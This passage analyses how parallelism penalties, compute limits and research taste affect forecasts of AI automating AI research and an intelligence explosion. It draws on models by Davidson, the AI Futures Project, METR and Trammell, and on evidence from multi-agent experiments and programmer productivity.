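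Historical data therefore determines only the ratio of λ to β. With λ = 1 and β = 3.2, adding researchers has no parallelism penalty and ideas get harder to find very quickly. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1.6, the penalty is severe but ideas get harder to find more slowly. Both pairs fit the historical data equally well, so it could not settle the commenters' disagreement.

Different pairings of λ and β predict different futures if the number of researchers suddenly rises. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a decade that begins when AI does as much research as people do, with AI research effort growing fivefold per year. By the end, technology is around 50 times its starting level, equal to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. The formula gives about this result with λ = 1. With λ = 0.5 and the matching β, technology reaches only about 15 times its starting level, equal to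 about 220 years of ordinary progress.

A harsh penalty removes two thirds of the technological progress but still leaves a couple of centuries' worth in ten years. This requires the same formula to hold while AI research effort grows almost ten-million-fold.

### How far timelines move

In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's compute-based method to estimate how quickly AI would go from doing some of the economy's work to doing nearly all of it. His model splits research on hardware and software into many tasks, which AI gradually takes over. The model raises each year's research input to the power of the parallelism penalty before adding it to the running total.

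With Davidson's settings, the model predicted full automation around 2040. One reviewer argued that the parallelism penalty should be much harsher and calculated that this change alone would move the date to 2045. Another reader objected to applying the penalty so widely. If AI takes over coding, which had been half of the research cycle, and does it almost instantly, the same number of researchers go through the cycle twice as fast. Nobody has joined the team, so there shouldn't be a penalty.

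This is a good objection, because automation in such a case shortens the chain of work instead of adding parallel workers. Whether it applies depends on how the company uses the agents. Researchers speed up if the agents finish each researcher's code sooner, but if the agents let each researcher run five projects at once, the company has something closer to five times as many researchers.

Other inputs have moved the forecast by more than this five-year delay. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson had expected, and with updated numbers his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

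The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, built its own model in several steps. It first adds up the coding done by people and AI and raises the total to a power of about 0.5, which it calls serial coding labour. It also raises the compute for experiments to the power 0.65. It then combines the two into the number of experiments the company can complete, X:

X = (a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

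C is the adjusted compute, L is the serial coding labour, a is the weight on compute, and ρ is about −0.155. Because ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other.

Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and compute stays fixed. A hundred times as many coders give ten times the serial labour, and the company completes 2.9 times as many experiments. With coders who are a hundred times as fast, it completes 6.7 times as many. Speed still helps more, but both gains are far below the 10 and 100 in the simple formula because the company runs short of compute either way. Even infinitely many coders would help only up to a limit, and the AI Futures Project is extremely unsure where that limit is, with a 90% interval for the speedup that runs from 2 to 201.

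The model then multiplies the experiments by "research taste", which is how well researchers choose directions and experiments and learn from the results. Its fastest scenarios come from AIs developing better taste, because this makes each experiment more valuable without requiring more of them. Extra coding matters less and less. Making AI workers smarter is thus a third option, besides making them faster or adding more of them, and it largely avoids both the parallelism penalty and the compute limit.

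The project's previous model gave median dates of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder, and the new one gives 2032. Most of the difference comes from better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, including smaller speedups before coding is fully automated. The project says these modelling changes affected its views more than the new evidence did. The exponent is only one of these changes, so it doesn't account for the whole delay.

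Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought progress after automation would probably be faster than the model predicted. He gave a 60% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within three years, compared with the model's 43%. One of his reasons was that a company with vast amounts of labour could switch to research that needs less compute.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) replaces the AI Futures model's 33 parameters with 8. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In this model the speed of software progress is proportional to

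(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ,

where L is human labour, f the fraction of tasks that AI has automated and C the compute. People work only on the tasks that remain, so automating 99% of tasks makes them a hundred times as productive per task. But METR's ranges imply an α of only about 0.1 to 0.35, so this hundredfold gain speeds up research by a factor of 1.6 to 5.

METR found that changing labour's share of research had little effect on the date of automation, so such a low exponent does not delay it much. In the model, compute grows 2.6-fold per year until 2029. At that rate, with METR's ranges, a hundredfold increase in labour has the same effect as only about eight months to two and a half years of growth in compute. The date depends much more on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how quickly better AI leads to more automation.

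METR also found that compute contributes more than labour to the growth of research output, partly because "the parallel labor added by automation doesn't effectively translate into serial labor". So the model does include a penalty for parallel labour, but the penalty doesn't change the date much. The result covers the years up to near-complete automation, but not the pace afterwards, when the number of AI researchers would grow fastest.

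### Can a growing population of AI researchers explode?

After full automation, AI researchers would improve the software they run on. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of improvement. Greater efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so it works like population growth. Greater capability raises the limit on what AI research can achieve but adds no researchers. In the paper's model, capability gains alone can't sustain exponential progress, because a fixed population of researchers falls behind as ideas get harder to find. An intelligence explosion in this model therefore needs more researchers, and so depends on how well they work in parallel.

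In a simple version, the number of AI researchers is proportional to the efficiency of the software, A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Past growth gives the ratio of λ to β, as before. Changing the penalty while keeping this ratio fixed changes how long an explosion takes, but can't turn it into a slowdown.

Suppose λ is twice β, and efficiency starts out growing at a rate that would double it in a year. In the model, efficiency becomes infinite after 2.9 years if λ = 1 and after 5.8 years if λ = 0.5. No real quantity becomes infinite, but halving λ makes the modeled explosion half as fast.

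Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that formulas of this kind go wrong when the number of researchers becomes very large. Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, imagines engineers who want to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers with today's tools will do it in ten minutes, because somebody has to identify improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds. But under the formula, with any λ above zero, enough engineers can make progress as fast as you like.

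He therefore adds a ceiling beyond which more researchers add nothing. The ceiling depends on "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. An accurate simulator would raise the ceiling for the factory by letting engineers test many changes at once. Anthropic's software for teams of AI agents raises it for programming.

What happens after automation then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

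- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual models are right.
- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but doesn't keep raising it.

The past isn't much help here either. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually kept up with the supply of researchers, so the ceiling rarely mattered. A population of researchers growing 4% per year would hardly push against that ceiling, but one growing fivefold might. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a milder version of this, in which a fast-growing AI population takes the most divisible tasks first, leaving each new researcher with work that is harder to share.

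The ceiling may be higher for AI researchers, whom Trammell expects to be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and context, and they can exchange code and experiment logs without years of training. This might produce a large jump when AI takes over from human researchers, but only once.

The similarity between copies of one model is also a weakness, because they tend to share its biases. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Shared mistakes limit parallel sampling in the same way. Trammell hopes developers will eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones, since neural networks are much easier to change than brains.

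Trammell proposes a direct test in which larger and larger groups of agents work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and each group's progress is measured after a fixed time. Because all the groups start from the same point and have the same amount of time, the results would mostly reflect the parallelism penalty and not the growing difficulty of ideas. They would also show the group size at which extra agents begin to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools change it.

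### Single agents against teams

Existing experiments are much more limited than that, and most test ordinary office or programming tasks instead of research. The best controlled comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which tested single agents and four kinds of team with the same tools and similar token budgets.

Teams did very well on financial analysis, where agents can look into different questions at the same time. A team with one agent coordinating the others performed about 81% better than a single agent. But on a planning task, where every action changes what is possible next, every team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent.

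A single agent has everything that has happened so far in one memory. A team has to pass this information in messages, which use tokens and can leave things out. Mistakes can also spread, and this problem was much worse when the agents worked independently than when a coordinator checked their results.

Teams had looked better in earlier tests. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, results improved steadily with team size and reached 89% with five agents. But those problems don't require an agent to act, see what happened and act again, as most research does. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* found that coordination overhead and spreading errors dominate in tasks that do require this.

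Equal token budgets allow a fair comparison of ways to organise a given amount of compute, but they make the test slightly harsh for the forecasts, because a company that adds agents would normally add tokens too. A team that does worse than one agent on the same budget might do better with ten times as many tokens, though it's hard to see how the extra tokens would help on strictly sequential tasks.

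In 2025, Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers did 90% better than a single agent on its internal test of research questions, most of which involved searching for information. Its teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about 4 times as many. Much of the advantage may therefore come from using nearly four times the compute rather than from teamwork. The test also suits teams because several agents can search for different things at once.

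*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents on application development tasks. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book *The Mythical Man-Month*, which claims that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Each agent used fewer tokens as the team grew to about eight agents, then more as it grew further.

Total token use grew throughout. Since use per agent is lowest at about eight, a team of 16 must use more than twice as many tokens as a team of eight. This is a drawback of larger teams for a company with a fixed amount of compute. But tokens per agent measure neither how soon the application was finished nor how good it was, so we can't infer the fastest team size from the optimum of eight or treat it as Trammell's ceiling.

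### Evidence from working programmers

Programmers have used AI long enough that its effects should show up outside experiments. In a paper introduced by the blog post *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. This fits the blogger's remark that engineering managers haven't seen their projects ship five times faster.

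A severe parallelism penalty or Amdahl's law could explain the gap equally well. If the penalty is the cause, 2.8 times as much coding produces 1.3 times as many releases because the exponent is about 0.25, as low as the last row of the table above. Under Amdahl's law, releases also rise by 30% if coding makes up 36% of the work for a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before.

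The two explanations lead to different forecasts. With an exponent of 0.25, a hundredfold increase in coding would still roughly triple the number of releases. By Amdahl's law, more coding could raise that number by at most about 56% until AI also took over testing, review and deciding what to build. Possibly, much of the extra code just wasn't worth releasing. The comparison is rough, since 180% is the top of a range.

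Large jobs that divide well can go very fast. For example, about 50 AI workflows ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, in 11 days. Calculating the speedup would require knowing how long a single workflow would have taken. A port is also close to an ideal case because the existing program already defines what the new one has to do, whereas research seldom starts with a finished version to copy.

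Anthropic's experience is more relevant, but most of the figures come from the company itself. It says its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. It has also reported roughly 30,000 agents running at once, but has found no sustained twofold acceleration.

A parallelism penalty of 0.5 isn't enough to explain this. With that penalty, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers that added 30,000 equally good agents would have 31 times as much labour and should progress 5.6 times as fast, so something else must be slowing the work. The agents may be much worse than researchers at everything except well-defined tasks. People may still have to choose the projects and check the results, and if that makes up half of the work, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to a factor of two. The agents may be waiting for experiments, or using chips that would otherwise run experiments. If AI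 mostly adds code that nobody would have paid a person to write, its share of the code greatly overstates its share of the progress.

Better data could distinguish between these explanations. Readers of a blog by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked Anthropic to clarify its estimates of how much AI speeds up the company's research. One noted that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had called better data on this a priority for the year. Another suggestion was for outsiders to write a survey for the laboratories to give their engineers.

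METR also suggests surveying laboratory employees, running repeated randomised trials and having judges assess transcripts of agents' work. It estimated that AI could do 25% to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, which would make human labour 1.3 to 2 times as productive. However, survey questions would have to be clear about what they measure. An engineer who gets twice as much done because agents are working on a second project has doubled the parallel labour, which speeds up research by about 40% if the exponent is 0.5.
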